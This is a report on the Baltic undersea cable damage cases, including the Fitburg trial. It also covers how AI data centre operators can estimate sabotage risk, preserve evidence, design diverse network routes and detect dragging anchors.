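On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Fitburg's Russian captain, Andrei Maksimenko, to three years and six months in prison. The Azerbaijani boatswain, Vusal Majidov, who was responsible for the deck equipment, received two years and ten months. Both sentences were longer than prosecutors had requested, according to RMF24's *Przez 130 km ciągnęli kotwicę po dnie Bałtyku. Uszkodzone kable i wyrok*. The three judges were unanimous.

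The condition of the anchor was the main difference from the Eagle S. Mediafax's *Un căpitan rus, condamnat la închisoare* reports the defence's argument that a technical fault could have released the anchor without the crew's knowledge. But the locking mechanism worked, and Finland's transport agency had found no serious technical faults on the ship. The anchor was up at departure and the track on the seabed began so far east that the court concluded someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters.

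The court also found that both men must have known the anchor was dragging, and that they had deliberately endangered infrastructure that society depends on. Majidov helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first contacted the crew. The captain received the longer sentence because he was responsible for navigating and running the ship.

English-language reports call the offence aggravated sabotage, aggravated criminal damage or aggravated criminal mischief. All three translate *törkeä tuhotyö*, the Finnish term in the Helsinki District Court's trial notice, *Käsittelytiedote* (2026). A headline that says the men committed sabotage may therefore suggest more than the court decided. The court found that they knowingly let the anchor drag across cables, but it did not find that they had acted for Russia or any other state.

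The court did not identify who lowered the anchor either. RMF24 reports that the court held the two men responsible for lowering it. But the Helsinki Times, whose account is more detailed and probably more reliable, reports that prosecutors had not claimed that Maksimenko gave the order or that Majidov took part. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident* reports that, at the time of the charges, prosecutors believed the crew had been trying to damage more cables when the authorities stopped the ship. This would have been a motive, but it is the prosecution's theory and not one of the court's reported findings.

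On jurisdiction, the judges reasoned much like the Court of Appeal. Finland was prosecuting foreigners on a foreign ship for two breaks in Estonia's EEZ, and the court accepted the case because the offences were intentional and had consequences in Finland. Both men can appeal, and PortNews reports that Maksimenko intends to. If the Supreme Court rejects this reasoning on jurisdiction in the Eagle S case, the Fitburg convictions could be overturned.

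### Estimating the chance of sabotage

An owner often has to act before any court has ruled. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, can help to keep the judgement consistent. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sabotage ÷ chance of the evidence if accident)

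Here sabotage means that someone lowered the anchor, or left it down, to damage a cable. Suppose an analyst thinks one in ten breaks of this kind is sabotage, which gives odds of 1 to 9. The ship came from a Russian port and dragged its anchor a long way. The analyst judges this evidence five times as likely under sabotage as under accident, so the new odds are 5 to 9. The probability of sabotage is 5/(5 + 9), or 36 per cent. Accident can therefore remain the more likely explanation even when the evidence fits sabotage much better.

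The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Odds of sabotage before the evidence | Evidence equally likely either way | Twice as likely under sabotage | Five times as likely | 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 40% | 63% | 87% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

Two careful analysts can look at the same ship and put the probability of sabotage at 5 per cent and 83 per cent because they started from different odds. An analyst who knows how often anchors break cables by accident will start low, while one who gives more weight to Russia's suspected attacks elsewhere in Europe will start higher. They should settle this difference before arguing about the ship.

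The likelihood ratio needs equal care. If 90 per cent of saboteurs' ships would come from Russian ports, but so would 45 per cent of ships that drag anchors by accident, coming from a Russian port only doubles the odds of sabotage. Toveri's point about deniability matters here because a saboteur who imitates an accident perfectly leaves evidence that is equally likely either way, so the analyst is left with the starting odds.

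Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice. If they treat a ship's use of a Russian port and its membership of the shadow fleet as independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of five, the second clue raises the probability of sabotage from 36 to 74 per cent. But most shadow-fleet ships use Russian ports, so the second clue should raise it much less.

An inspection can change the probability of sabotage more than another suspicious detail about the route. Suppose the probability is again 36 per cent, and investigators find that the securing mechanism failed, as on the Eagle S. If such a failure is three times as likely in an accident, the probability of sabotage falls to 16 per cent. If they instead find a working mechanism, as on the Fitburg, and this is four times as likely under sabotage, the probability rises to 69 per cent. Both ratios are illustrative. Even 69 per cent would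 be far too low for a conviction, and it would not show whether a state gave the order.

### Acting when the cause stays unknown

The owner of a data centre rarely needs to know whether a cable was cut by accident or sabotage before restoring service, because the cable carries no traffic in either case. Repairs and rerouting over other links should therefore start at once, while investigators look into the cause.

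The cause matters more for judging what could happen next. Suppose a site uses two cables that fail independently, each once every three years, and each repair takes ten days. Both would be out together for an average of about 44 minutes a year. But a saboteur could cut both at once, and a 1 per cent chance of that each year would add an average of 2.4 hours a year, more than three times as much as the accidental failures. An owner who thinks most Baltic breaks were accidents still has good reason to plan for a simultaneous attack.

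Estimating the probability of sabotage also helps an owner decide on temporary precautions. Suppose two weeks of extra guards cost €50,000 and would prevent a €1 million loss if saboteurs struck again at the site. The guards are worth hiring if the chance of such an attack in those two weeks exceeds 5 per cent. If there is a 36 per cent chance that the break was sabotage, and a one-in-five chance that saboteurs would attack the site within two weeks, the overall chance of an attack is about 7 per cent and the owner should hire the guards. If the chance of sabotage is only 18 per cent, the overall chance falls below 4 per cent and the guards are not worth the cost.

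Owners should decide on such thresholds before an incident, when there is less pressure to react to headlines. They should also avoid publicly accusing a ship or a country. An early accusation can be wrong, and it may make witnesses and the ship's owner less willing to cooperate. The cause can affect who pays, because some insurance policies exclude damage by states or treat it separately. Owners should find out in advance whether they or the insurer would have to prove the cause.

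### What a data centre operator should record

No single organisation has all the evidence needed to attribute an attack. The operator can help most by establishing when the damage happened and what effects it had. Answering the last question in the table usually requires intelligence that no company can collect.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| When and where did the link fail? | Alarms, signal measurements, location of the fault | Cable owner, data centre operator |
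| Which ship was there? | Tracking signals, marks on the seabed, a lost anchor | Coastguard, police |
| Why was the anchor down? | Condition of the securing mechanism | Investigators who can board the ship |
| Did the crew know? | Speed, engine data, radio messages, voyage data recorder | The ship, traffic controllers |
| Did a state order it? | Messages, payments, informants | Intelligence services |

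In the Fitburg investigation, underwater surveys found drag marks that led directly to Elisa's damaged cable, according to Schuler (2026), in *Finland Says Ship Dragged Anchor for 'Tens of Kilometers'*. If an operator has recorded exactly when a link failed, investigators can compare the marks with the ship's position at that time. Ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and an operator near the coast can save the public AIS data for the hours around a fault.

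Accurate clocks are essential. The Eagle S hit its last two cables four minutes apart, and at the ship's average speed, a clock that was five minutes wrong would misplace it by more than a kilometre and could reverse the order of the two breaks. All network equipment should take its time from the same reliable source, and the log should state the time zone. Operators should also keep the original measurements, since a summary may leave out a weakening signal shortly before the link failed.

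Operators should also record the effects of a fault, because these influenced both Finnish cases. Finland argued that it had jurisdiction because the damage had consequences there, but in 2025 the District Court found those consequences too minor for the main charge. The record should include which services stopped, how many customers noticed, how long the disruption lasted and what it cost. If backup links prevented an outage, the operator should record how much spare capacity remained, since this shows what another break would have done.

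Damage at the data centre calls for similar care. After a transformer fire, staff should photograph the scene and keep the damaged parts once the firefighters have finished. They should also save camera recordings, entry records, maintenance reports and control system logs. An insider could alter these records, so copies should go automatically to another site where local staff can't change them. The operator should note who has handled each item, in case a defence lawyer challenges the evidence.

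Ordinary faults belong in the same record. A company that investigates only suspicious failures cannot know how often its pumps, switches and cables fail on their own, so it has no sound starting estimate of how likely a suspicious failure is to be sabotage.

Companies also need to keep evidence long enough for legal proceedings. The Eagle S case was still open 22 months after the damage, and logs deleted after 90 days would have been gone before prosecutors brought charges. Privacy laws may limit how long an owner can keep routine camera recordings, but staff can save the relevant footage as soon as they suspect deliberate damage and ask the police what else to preserve.

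## Designing network links that survive cut cables

An operator that has logged a cable fault for investigators has to keep working until a ship repairs the cable. How much the operator loses depends mainly on what its computers are doing.

| Work | What has to cross the network | If one cable fails | If every outside link fails for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one campus | Data before the run, checkpoint copies during it | Almost no effect | The run continues, but the copies elsewhere go out of date |
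| Training across several sites | Terabytes at every step | Slower training, or a stop | The sites train separately or stop |
| Inference for distant users | Small amounts of text | Slightly slower answers | Users need another site |
| Moving data and weights | Terabytes or more, at a time the owner can choose | A delay of hours | A long wait, or a courier |

### Training on one campus

A training run inside one campus needs very little data from outside. According to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), current language models learn from about 10 trillion tokens of text. At 4 bytes a token, that is 40 terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s connection can deliver in about nine hours. Once the text is on site, a cut cable doesn't interrupt the run. Video takes up far more space. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) takes more than nine days to deliver over the same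 connection, so a cut cable can delay a company that is still collecting video.

The cut does stop checkpoints from leaving the site. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, assuming 14 bytes per parameter, takes up 14 terabytes, far more than the finished weights, and takes about three hours to send at 10 Gbit/s. If the link is out for ten days and the site burns down on the tenth, the company loses ten days of training that an up-to-date off-site copy would have saved.

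### Training across several sites

Engineers usually split a training run between sites using data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated so the copies stay the same.

For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every training step. *GeoPipe* (2025), a proposed system for this kind of training, used links with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits a second over 120 kilometres. At that rate the exchange takes five seconds, but at 10 Gbit/s it takes 27 minutes. If the chips need ten seconds to calculate each step, the slower link would leave them idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can compress the changes or exchange them less often, but an ordinary backup connection still has far too little capacity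 to replace the main one.

AI companies are already building links of this kind over land. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct connection between two of its Fairwater campuses, about 1,000 kilometres apart. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre to its AI network in a year. Careless digging could damage this link, although a broken undersea cable would not affect it.

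Estimates differ on how far apart the sites can be. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run could use 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* simulates training at two sites up to 1,000 kilometres apart and warns that delays over even tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle. Both can be right, because a run tolerates delay much better when its steps are long and its exchanges few. But both rest on models, and neither covers how a broken link would affect a run of that size.

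A slow network link can delay training more than a dead one, because the network sends traffic around a dead link but keeps using a slow one. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) found this effect in simulated faults in the network of a 96-GPU cluster. The average slowdown in training was at most 1.8 per cent when a link lost a quarter of its capacity, but reached 34.8 per cent in the worst arrangement when it lost three-quarters. The advantage of a complete failure is less certain for links between distant sites, where there may be no other route with enough capacity.

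Repeated short failures also waste a lot of time. Restarting a large run can take tens of minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery. If a damaged link fails ten times a day and each restart takes half an hour, the run loses five hours a day. The operator would do better to switch the link off until engineers have repaired it.

Software may eventually make training less sensitive to bad links. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (Weintraub, Banner and Orda, 2025) describes a method for training when the network randomly loses packets, the small units in which networks send data. With 10 per cent of packets lost, a standard measure of the model's quality changed by no more than 0.8 per cent. The test used 64 GPUs and a model of 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the example model here. A cut cable is also a different problem from random loss,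 because it stops all of its packets at once.

Before a long run starts, the owner should therefore decide what each site will do if the link fails. One site can carry on alone from the latest checkpoint while the other does different work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and producing artificial training data among the jobs it can assign to its linked sites. Without such work, a site the size of New Carlisle would waste about $150 million if it sat idle for ten days.

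### Inference and the delay from a detour

An inference site rarely loses its distant users when one cable fails. The busy example site has 32 Gbit/s of traffic, even with a generous allowance for images and documents, and other cables can easily carry that if the owner has arranged it. But if the computers that check passwords and payments are abroad, a cut cable may stop users from logging in even though the model is running normally. The owner needs a copy of those services on the same side of the sea as the chips.

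A detour does add delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through glass fibre, so:

extra round-trip delay = 2 × extra distance × 5 microseconds per kilometre

A detour of 1,000 kilometres adds 10 milliseconds (ms) to a round trip. Someone who waits ten seconds for a long answer won't notice an extra 10 ms, or even 100 ms. Delays matter more for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many small steps. If an agent contacts a distant database 50 times in a row, an extra 100 ms on each round trip adds five seconds.

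Packet loss can be worse than delay, because the sender has to send lost packets again and slows down to avoid losing more. A standard approximation gives the top speed of one ordinary internet connection:

speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √share of packets lost)

A connection with 1,460-byte packets, a 30 ms round trip and one packet in 10,000 lost reaches about 47 Mbit/s. If a detour raises the round trip to 130 ms and congestion raises the loss to one packet in 100, the speed falls to about 1.1 Mbit/s. Companies that move model weights can use many connections at once or software that slows down less when packets are lost. But if the backup route is full, extra connections only take capacity from other users.

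### What happened to traffic in the Baltic

The RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. The larger devices, called anchors, contact each other every four minutes and record the delay and any lost packets. Aben used the anchors' measurements in *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* to study the two cable breaks of November 2024.

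When C-Lion1 failed, delay rose on about 30 per cent of the paths between 12 anchors in Finland and 100 in Germany, and on 20 per cent it rose by at least 5 ms. When the cable between Sweden and Lithuania broke, delay rose on about 20 per cent of the paths between those countries, and by 10 to 20 ms on the worst-affected tenth. If the whole increase came from distance, the traffic was taking detours of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres. Aben found no increase in packet loss when either cable broke.

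The lack of packet loss is good evidence that the other links had spare capacity. Aben argues that if they had been overloaded, packets would have been lost or delay would have risen gradually, but delay rose in a single step. Measurements by the internet company Cloudflare support him. In *Resilient Internet connectivity in Europe mitigates impact from multiple cable cuts*, Belson found little or no effect on the affected countries and credits the many alternative routes.

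*Analysing the Baltic Sea Cable Breaks with RIPE Atlas* (Viviers, 2025) tracked the routes on 2,141 paths between Germany and Finland. On 30 per cent of them, traffic moved to different companies' networks, and on another 49 per cent it took a different route inside the same networks. The addresses along the remaining paths did not change. *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Stergiopoulos, 2025) counts these unchanged paths as traffic that moved to another cable. Some of it probably did, but a path that had never used the C-Lion1 cable would also show no change, and only about 5 per cent of the unchanged paths slowed by more than 3 ms.

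Aben could not tell which paths had used the broken cables, and he knew of no full public record of who uses which part of a cable. The data in these studies therefore can't show how close the remaining links were to their limit or what another break would have done. The data also describes ordinary internet traffic, not the connections of companies that rented capacity only on C-Lion1.

The break near Gotland in January 2025 also added 5 to 20 ms of latency without packet loss. But according to Stergiopoulos, that cable was not repaired until 28 February, 33 days later. C-Lion1's two repairs each took less than two weeks, and an owner who has planned only for a repair that short could run out of reserves during a longer one. Six weeks is a safer assumption for a telecom cable in the Baltic.

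### What happened in the Red Sea

Late on 5 September 2025, several cables failed in the Red Sea, a route for much of the internet traffic between Europe and Asia. A dragged anchor probably caused the damage. Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company, identified four damaged cables and found longer delays at all three of the largest cloud providers. The connection between Amazon's Mumbai and Frankfurt regions had intermittent long delays for days, even though Amazon controls both ends and can choose the route between them.

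The effects were much larger than in the Baltic. Stergiopoulos found that the delay between France and India rose by about 100 ms, as if the route had become 10,000 kilometres longer. On one path, traffic from Mumbai to Europe went through the United States instead of the Middle East. Packet loss also rose, which suggests the remaining links were short of capacity.

Packet loss was worst near the damaged cables. Hicks reports in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News* that traffic between Amazon and Europe took 100 to 200 ms longer but lost hardly any packets. Traffic from the Saudi capital, Riyadh, did lose packets, because its international routes usually pass through the landing stations at Jeddah. Riyadh is hundreds of kilometres from the coast, so an owner can't judge a site's dependence on undersea cables from its distance to the sea.

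| Cables | Paths measured | Extra round-trip delay | Increase in packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden–Lithuania, November 2024 | Sweden–Lithuania | 10–20 ms on the worst tenth | None seen |
| C-Lion1, November 2024 | Finland–Germany | 5 ms or more on a fifth | None seen |
| Latvia–Gotland, January 2025 | Selected paths | 5–20 ms | None seen |
| Four cables off West Africa, March 2024 | Britain–South Africa | 20–30 ms | Yes |
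| Four cables in the Red Sea, September 2025 | France–India | About 100 ms | Yes |

The three Baltic rows each describe the loss of one cable between countries that had several other links. The two rows with packet loss each describe four cables failing close together. In West Africa, an underwater landslide broke all four together. Distance and spare capacity also differ between the regions, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the mild effects in the Baltic as typical.

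Microsoft was unusually open about the Red Sea cuts. IsDown's *Multiple subsea fiber cuts in the Red Sea impacting global communications* (2025) reproduces its first notice and a later one. In the first, issued before the working week began in the region, Microsoft warned customers about longer delays. In the later notice, it said traffic was still flowing over other routes but delays would not return to normal until ships had repaired the cables in the coming weeks. According to Kentik, Azure may have been one of the least affected clouds, but it got most of the bad press because its competitors stayed silent.

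Even an honest notice from a supplier may come too late to be useful. Microsoft said the disruption began at 05:45 GMT on 6 September, about seven hours after Kentik saw most of the changes. Kentik could not match Microsoft's time to any effect it had measured. A data centre operator should measure delay and loss on its own routes rather than wait for a warning.

### Why shared corridors matter more than the number of cables

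Suppose a site has two cables. Each fails once every five years and takes 15 days to repair, so each is out of service for 15 days in 1,826, or 0.82 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both are out 0.0082 × 0.0082, or 0.0067 per cent, of the time. A year has 8,766 hours, so the site has no cable for an average of 0.6 hours a year, which is equivalent to an outage of about a week once every 300 years.

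If both cables cross the same shipping lane, one ship can cut both. If that happens once every ten years and leaves both out of service for ten days, it adds an average of 24 hours of outage a year, 40 times as much as the independent failures.

| Arrangement | Average time without any cable |
|---|---|
| Two cables, separate corridors | 0.6 hours a year |
| Two cables, same corridor | 24.6 hours a year |
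| Three cables, same corridor | 24 hours a year |
| Three cables, one in a separate corridor | Less than 0.3 hours a year |

The last row assumes that the third cable fails as often as the others. Adding a third cable in the same corridor prevents about 35 minutes of outage a year, while laying the second cable on a different route prevents a day. The result doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a shared accident would have to be rarer than once in 400 years to matter less than two independent failures. In just over two years, investigators have linked three ships in the Gulf of Finland to damage to more than one line each.

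The downtime also won't be spread evenly. An average of twenty-four hours a year will mean nine good years and then ten days without a connection, which is harder for the owner to tolerate than one day each year.

### Landing stations

Cables that take different routes across the sea may still come ashore at the same landing station. Barbara Paoletti, a former US State Department adviser, argues in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA that governments have paid too little attention to these stations. Broken cables have not yet caused a general internet collapse, because traffic moved to other cables. But damage to a shared station can cut off all of its cables at once, and people can reach it without a ship.

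Paoletti begins with a hypothetical attack on a landing station and doesn't cite a real one. Her engineering argument still holds, since a fire or power failure at the station would have the same effect. She recommends national standards for access, fences and backup power, and asks governments to consider moving some cables to other landing points.

Singapore plans to double its cable connections to more than 50 and add to its present two landing sites, according to the technology news site TechSpot. More cables alone would give little protection against the loss of a site, because with only two sites an average of about 25 cables would land at each.

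### Mapping and buying separate paths

An owner who wants separate paths must find out where the existing cables run. Two telephone companies may sell capacity on the same cable, or on different cables in the same trench, without their sales staff knowing. The owner should ask each supplier for a map of the physical route from the data centre to the users, including ducts, bridges, buildings, landing stations and sea crossings. Suppliers treat these maps as confidential, so the owner will usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It should protect the combined map as carefully as a plan of its own building.

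Staff should then mark every place where two paths come within a few hundred metres of each other on land, or cross the same shipping route at sea. They also need to ask how each path is powered, because long land routes have amplifiers roughly every 80 to 100 kilometres, and these will shut down in a regional blackout once their batteries run out.

Traffic may not follow the routes on paper maps, so maps alone are not enough. At a meeting of network operators in Riga, a RIPE NCC researcher described traffic between neighbouring countries that passed through the United States, Russia and even Venezuela (Burdiek, 2026, *RIPE NCC Days Baltics*). The causes included a shortage of cross-border links and too little use of local exchanges, where networks hand traffic directly to each other. A simple daily route trace would show an owner when traffic starts to take such a detour.

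The contract should name the route and forbid the supplier to change it without notice. Otherwise the supplier may move the second path into the first one's duct to save money, and the owner won't know until both fail. Separate paths usually cost more than two lines from the same supplier. The owner can compare that extra cost with the cost of losing 24 hours of service a year, or whatever figure fits its own routes.

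### Reserving capacity and testing it

A backup path is useful only if it has enough spare capacity. If a site divides its traffic equally between *n* links, each link must normally use no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity so that the others can carry all the traffic when one fails. The limit is 50 per cent with two links and 67 per cent with three. If two links are each 60 per cent full and one fails, the other has to drop a sixth of the combined traffic.

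Owners can pay to reserve backup capacity. Cheaper contracts promise to restore service only if the supplier has room, and after a major break every customer will want the same spare fibres. Owners should also decide in advance which traffic goes first. Alarms, staff access and user requests can take priority, while copies of model weights and data wait until night.

A backup link is best tested during busy hours. Kentik's *Cloud Observer* describes maintenance on a single Asia–Europe cable that added about 40 ms of delay to many cloud connections. The increase was steady for Amazon and Google, but on Microsoft's network the delay rose and fell with the working day, a pattern that a test at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could miss.

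Automatic systems may also fail to react. On 4 September 2025, the day before the Red Sea cuts, damaged fibre paths in Bulgaria left one of Google's network sites in Sofia with too little capacity. Hicks reports that Google services in south-eastern Europe had problems for about an hour, until engineers moved the traffic by hand.

Repairing a cut link can cause more disruption than the cut itself. In March 2025 a drill struck fibre that served part of Microsoft's East US region, while a router there was already down for maintenance. Packet loss after the cut peaked at 0.02 per cent, according to Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2025), a software company's copy of Microsoft's own review. That night, as technicians repaired the fibres, a faulty tool sent traffic back before there was enough capacity. Loss peaked at 0.55 per cent, and the congestion spread to availability zones that the cut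 had not affected.

A good test copies these conditions. After warning users and a supervisor, staff switch off the main path on a working day and leave it off for several hours. They measure delay, packet loss, failed logins and the time each answer takes. Then they repeat the test with a router out of service, and bring the main path back in stages. Speakers at the Riga meeting also recommended tests on live networks, since equipment that passes in a laboratory can still fail in use.

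### What satellites can carry

Satellites can carry some traffic when undersea cables are cut. After the Red Sea cuts, one of Yemen's two main networks switched some traffic to a satellite service, according to Kentik. But the available capacity is usually far too small for an AI data centre. The table assumes a terminal that can send 40 Mbit/s.

| Task | Amount of data | Time or terminals needed |
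|---|---|---|
| Alarms, remote control and staff messages | A few Mbit/s | One terminal |
| Text answers from the busy example site, without overheads | 320 Mbit/s | Eight terminals |
| The same site with images and documents | 32 Gbit/s | 800 terminals |
| One copy of the 1 TB model | 8 trillion bits | 2.3 days on one terminal |
| One exchange between two training sites | 16 trillion bits | 4.6 days on one terminal |

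Hundreds of terminals in one place would also compete for the same satellites. A few are worth having, because engineers can use them to shut down equipment safely and find out what has happened outside. Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, add only tens of milliseconds to each round trip, while those in geostationary orbit, almost 36,000 kilometres up, add nearly half a second. Both kinds usually send data down to a ground station that relies on fibre, so the owner should ask where that station is and which cables it uses.

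### A hypothetical site in Finland

Finland already has large data centres that serve customers abroad, including one that Google has run in Hamina since 2011. Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt site near Helsinki that runs models for German customers and fine-tunes them at night. Its traffic can reach northern Germany by at least four routes. The lengths below are rough assumptions, except for the direct cable's, which is based on C-Lion1.

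| Route | Length | Extra round-trip delay | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct undersea cable | 1,200 km | None | Anchors in the Gulf of Finland and along the Baltic |
| Cable to Estonia, then land through Poland | 2,000 km | 8 ms | Anchors in the Gulf of Finland |
| Cable to Sweden, then south through Denmark | 1,800 km | 6 ms | Anchors between Finland and Sweden |
| Land through northern Finland and Sweden, then Denmark | 3,000 km | 18 ms | Digging, fires and shared ducts |

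The direct cable and the northern land route are a much better pair than the direct cable and the Estonian route, because the Eagle S damaged both C-Lion1 and cables between Finland and Estonia on the same afternoon. A buyer who compared only owners and countries could miss this risk. The northern route adds 18 ms, too little for German users to notice. It still has to cross the narrow straits around Denmark, and the buyer should check that it does not meet the direct cable again in Germany.

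Land cables also break. De Kock (2025), another RIPE NCC researcher, lists a cut in a land cable between Finland and Sweden on 3 December 2024. C-Lion1 had returned to service five days earlier, so the two cables were nearly out of service at the same time.

C-Lion1 was out for about 23 days that winter. If it were out that long every two years, it would be unavailable 3.2 per cent of the time. If the land route also failed for a day twice a year, both would be out at the same time for an average of about an hour and a half a year. Many services could tolerate that, but the estimate holds only if no single event can affect both routes.

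The site's traffic might reach 32 Gbit/s, plus 10 Gbit/s for checkpoints and weights. The company could therefore buy a 100 Gbit/s connection on each route and run its whole service on either one. It would also keep its current models on some chips in Germany, because it could not send them there after the links failed. The German chips would cover the remaining hour and a half and any longer disaster.

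Losing one undersea power cable is unlikely to black out a data centre in Finland, because the country also has overland power lines to Sweden in the far north. But a break while Finland is importing electricity could raise prices there, which matters more over a whole winter than from day to day. The Estlink 2 outage after the Eagle S incident lasted 177 days. Over an outage that long, each increase of €10 per megawatt-hour would cost a 100-megawatt site about €4.2 million.

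The worst case is losing a power cable and the direct data cable together. A single anchor can break both, as the Eagle S's did. If an electricity shortage then led to power cuts in Finland, the company would want to move its German users to the chips in Germany, and it would need a working network link to do so. It should therefore plan to make that move over the northern land route and check that the route's amplifiers have enough backup power to last through the power cuts.

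## Detecting, stopping and repairing damage at sea

When a ship breaks an undersea cable, a data centre operator can move its traffic to another route, but it relies on the cable's owner to notice the fault, a coastguard to find and stop the ship, and a specialised crew to repair the cable. The Fitburg incident is the easiest to follow from the first alarm, because the trial made much of the incident's timeline public.

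### The Fitburg, from first alarm to halt

At about 5 a.m. on 31 December 2025, Elisa discovered a fault on one of its cables between Finland and Estonia, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Detains General Cargo Ship Suspected of Damaging Subsea Cables* (2025). Arelion reported a fault on another cable soon afterwards. The Finnish Border Guard, which also serves as the coastguard, identified the cargo ship Fitburg as the likely cause and first contacted it at 6:15.

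The crew replied that nothing was wrong. According to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Merikaapelivaurioista syytetty pursimies herätettiin tarkistamaan ankkuria*, a Finnish report from the trial, the boatswain said that he was woken to check the anchor, that its extra securing wires were in place, and that he couldn't see whether it was up because frozen mud blocked the opening. The court did not believe he was unaware that the anchor was dragging. But even an honest crew may be mistaken, so a coastguard can't rely on its answer.

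The Border Guard therefore sent a helicopter, and its crew saw that one of the ship's anchors appeared to be down, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*. The authorities ordered the ship to stop, raise its anchor and enter Finnish territorial waters, the German broadcaster DW reported. By then the Fitburg had dragged its anchor for about two hours after the first contact, so the drag must have ended at about 8:15.

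| Step | The Fitburg | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the dragging anchor before it does damage | No warning on public record | Traffic controllers, coastguard |
| Notice the fault | About 5:00 | Cable owner, customers who monitor their own links |
| Call the ship | 6:15 | Coastguard, traffic controllers |
| Check the crew's answer | Helicopter sees an anchor down | Coastguard, navy |
| Stop the ship | About 8:15 | Coastguard, if the crew obeys or the law permits force |
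| Board and question the crew | Same day | Police |
| Survey the seabed | Following days | Coastguard, navy |
| Repair the cable | After the survey | Owner's contractors |

The telecom company Elisa, not a patrol, raised the first alarm. This is common, according to *Deterring Russia Beneath the Waves* (Paukkunen and Black, 2026). A data centre's network staff can help by immediately telling the cable's owner the exact time of a fault. At the Eagle S's average speed of 14 kilometres an hour, a ship covers more than 17 kilometres in the 75 minutes between Elisa's discovery and the first radio call.

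### Spotting a dragging anchor from a ship's movements

Coastguards could act sooner if they noticed a dragging anchor before it reached a cable. Most large ships have to carry an AIS transmitter, which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while they are moving. Receivers on shore typically pick up the signal from tens of kilometres away, and satellites cover the open sea.

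AIS has no sensor on the anchor, so monitoring software looks for signs in a ship's movement that its anchor is dragging. It compares each ship's speed with its earlier speed and with that of similar ships nearby, and raises an alarm if the ship slows near a cable without an obvious reason. Another sign is sideways drift, when the ship moves in a different direction from the one its bow points in. Traffic controllers can then call the ship and ask the crew to check the anchor.

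Ships also slow down for harmless reasons, such as engine trouble, ice or a strong headwind. If 100 ships a day crossed a group of cables and one in 100 slowed down enough to trigger a false alarm, controllers would get 365 false alarms a year. If two ships a year dragged an anchor there and the software detected both, only about one alarm in 180 would be genuine. Controllers can radio every suspicious ship at that rate, but sending a helicopter to each one would be too expensive, so they need further evidence before they send one.

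The intentions of fishing boats are particularly difficult to judge. TechRadar's *US Marines head to the Baltic Sea to help NATO mission* cites a newspaper investigation that logged more than 500 incidents in which 17 Russian trawlers loitered over cables linking Britain to Europe and the United States, or followed their routes. Some may have been mapping the cables. But trawlers move slowly and cross the same ground repeatedly when they fish, so tracking data alone can't show what each boat was doing.

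A crew can also switch off its ship's transmitter or broadcast a false position, and jamming of satellite navigation can make other ships unintentionally broadcast wrong positions. Coastal radar will still detect a large ship that has stopped transmitting, and the missing signal gives the coastguard a reason to look. In bad weather, when anchors are most likely to come loose, aircraft may be unable to fly out and check.

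### Using the cable as a sensor

The fibre in a cable can itself detect a dragging anchor. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment on shore sends laser pulses down a fibre, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter a little of the light back. Vibrations stretch the fibre slightly and change the returning light. The time the light takes to return gives the location:

distance = speed of light in the fibre × return time ÷ 2

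At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a change that arrives after 0.5 milliseconds comes from a point 50 kilometres away.

The returning light becomes too weak to read after roughly 100 kilometres, and the amplifiers on a long cable usually block it. Equipment at both ends could therefore monitor all of a short crossing between Finland and Estonia, but only about 200 of C-Lion1's 1,173 kilometres. Another method, which tracks changes in the polarisation of light (the direction in which its waves vibrate), works over much longer distances but locates disturbances less precisely.

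Waves, passing ships and fishing gear also shake a cable, so fibre sensing causes false alarms too. Its warning may also be short. If the equipment first detects an anchor 1 kilometre away and the ship is moving at 14 kilometres an hour, the anchor will reach the cable in just over four minutes. That is too little time to save the cable, though it may be enough to save the next one in the ship's path. Operators can use the fibre to confirm that something is dragging along the seabed and AIS to identify the ship above it.

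### Three ships and three responses

| | Yi Peng 3 | Eagle S | Fitburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines cut or damaged | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| First damage to first known contact | No contact known during the drag | 2 hours 54 minutes | About 1 hour 15 minutes |
| First contact to end of drag | – | About 3 hours 30 minutes | About 2 hours |
| First damage to end of drag | At least 18 hours | About 6 hours 25 minutes | About 3 hours 15 minutes |
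| Foreign investigators on board | About a month later | Next day | Same day |

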